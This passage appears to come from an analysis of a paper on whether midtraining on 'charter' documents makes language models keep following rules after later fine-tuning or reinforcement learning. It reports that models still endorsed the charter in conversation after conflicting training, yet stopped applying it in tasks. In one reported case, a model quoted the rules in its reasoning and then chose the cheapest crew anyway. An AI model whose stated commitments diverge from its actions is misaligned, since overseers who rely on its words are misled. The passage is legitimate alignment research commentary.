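Both versions of fine-tuning had the same number of examples, so the drop from 90% to 13% resulted from the content of 164 examples, not from the amount of later training. In most other configurations, the midtrained models also did little or no better than their controls once the conflicting examples were present.

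The paper gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. It says each example is 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so the 164 examples must total between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which rules out 45,000. For the total to be 180,000, nearly all the examples would have to be close to the maximum length, unless the count includes repeated passes through the data. The most plausible figure is 80,000, or about 490 tokens per example. On any of these counts, the conflicting examples make up less than a thousandth of the midtraining tokens.

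That comparison makes midtraining look more fragile than it is, because the two kinds of token aren't equivalent. The conflicting examples came last and demonstrated the exact task in the test. The other 98% of the fine-tuning data favored neither motive, so all the evidence in that stage favored the same motive.

The models also retained the content of the documents. After the conflicting examples, the charter model could still explain the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as the model trained only on ambiguous examples. The effect would therefore have appeared to last if measured only with questions about the charter, even though it had disappeared from the assignments.

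The documents also helped with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but two of its seven rules for choosing a crew never affected the answer. Control models learned the other five rules as well as the midtrained models did. On the two undemonstrated rules, midtraining raised the success rate from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These gains shrank when the midtraining documents described the two rules without worked examples.

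In a second setting, an invented version of Python, the result was less favourable. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the demonstrated rules more often but the undemonstrated ones less often.

The effect was also weaker when reinforcement learning replaced supervised examples. On a version of Gemma with the midtraining change grafted on, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over the control after supervised training on ambiguous cases, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often discussed the charter's rules in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This comparison is less well controlled than the others because the charter graft came from 190 million tokens of training and the control graft from 50 million.

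Most of these conditions had one seed, but the drop after conflicting examples appeared in three base models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Rerunning the later stages with new seeds would take much less compute than repeating midtraining, and would show how reliably later training preserves or removes the effect in one midtrained model. The team would also need to repeat midtraining to find out whether the documents usually have that effect.
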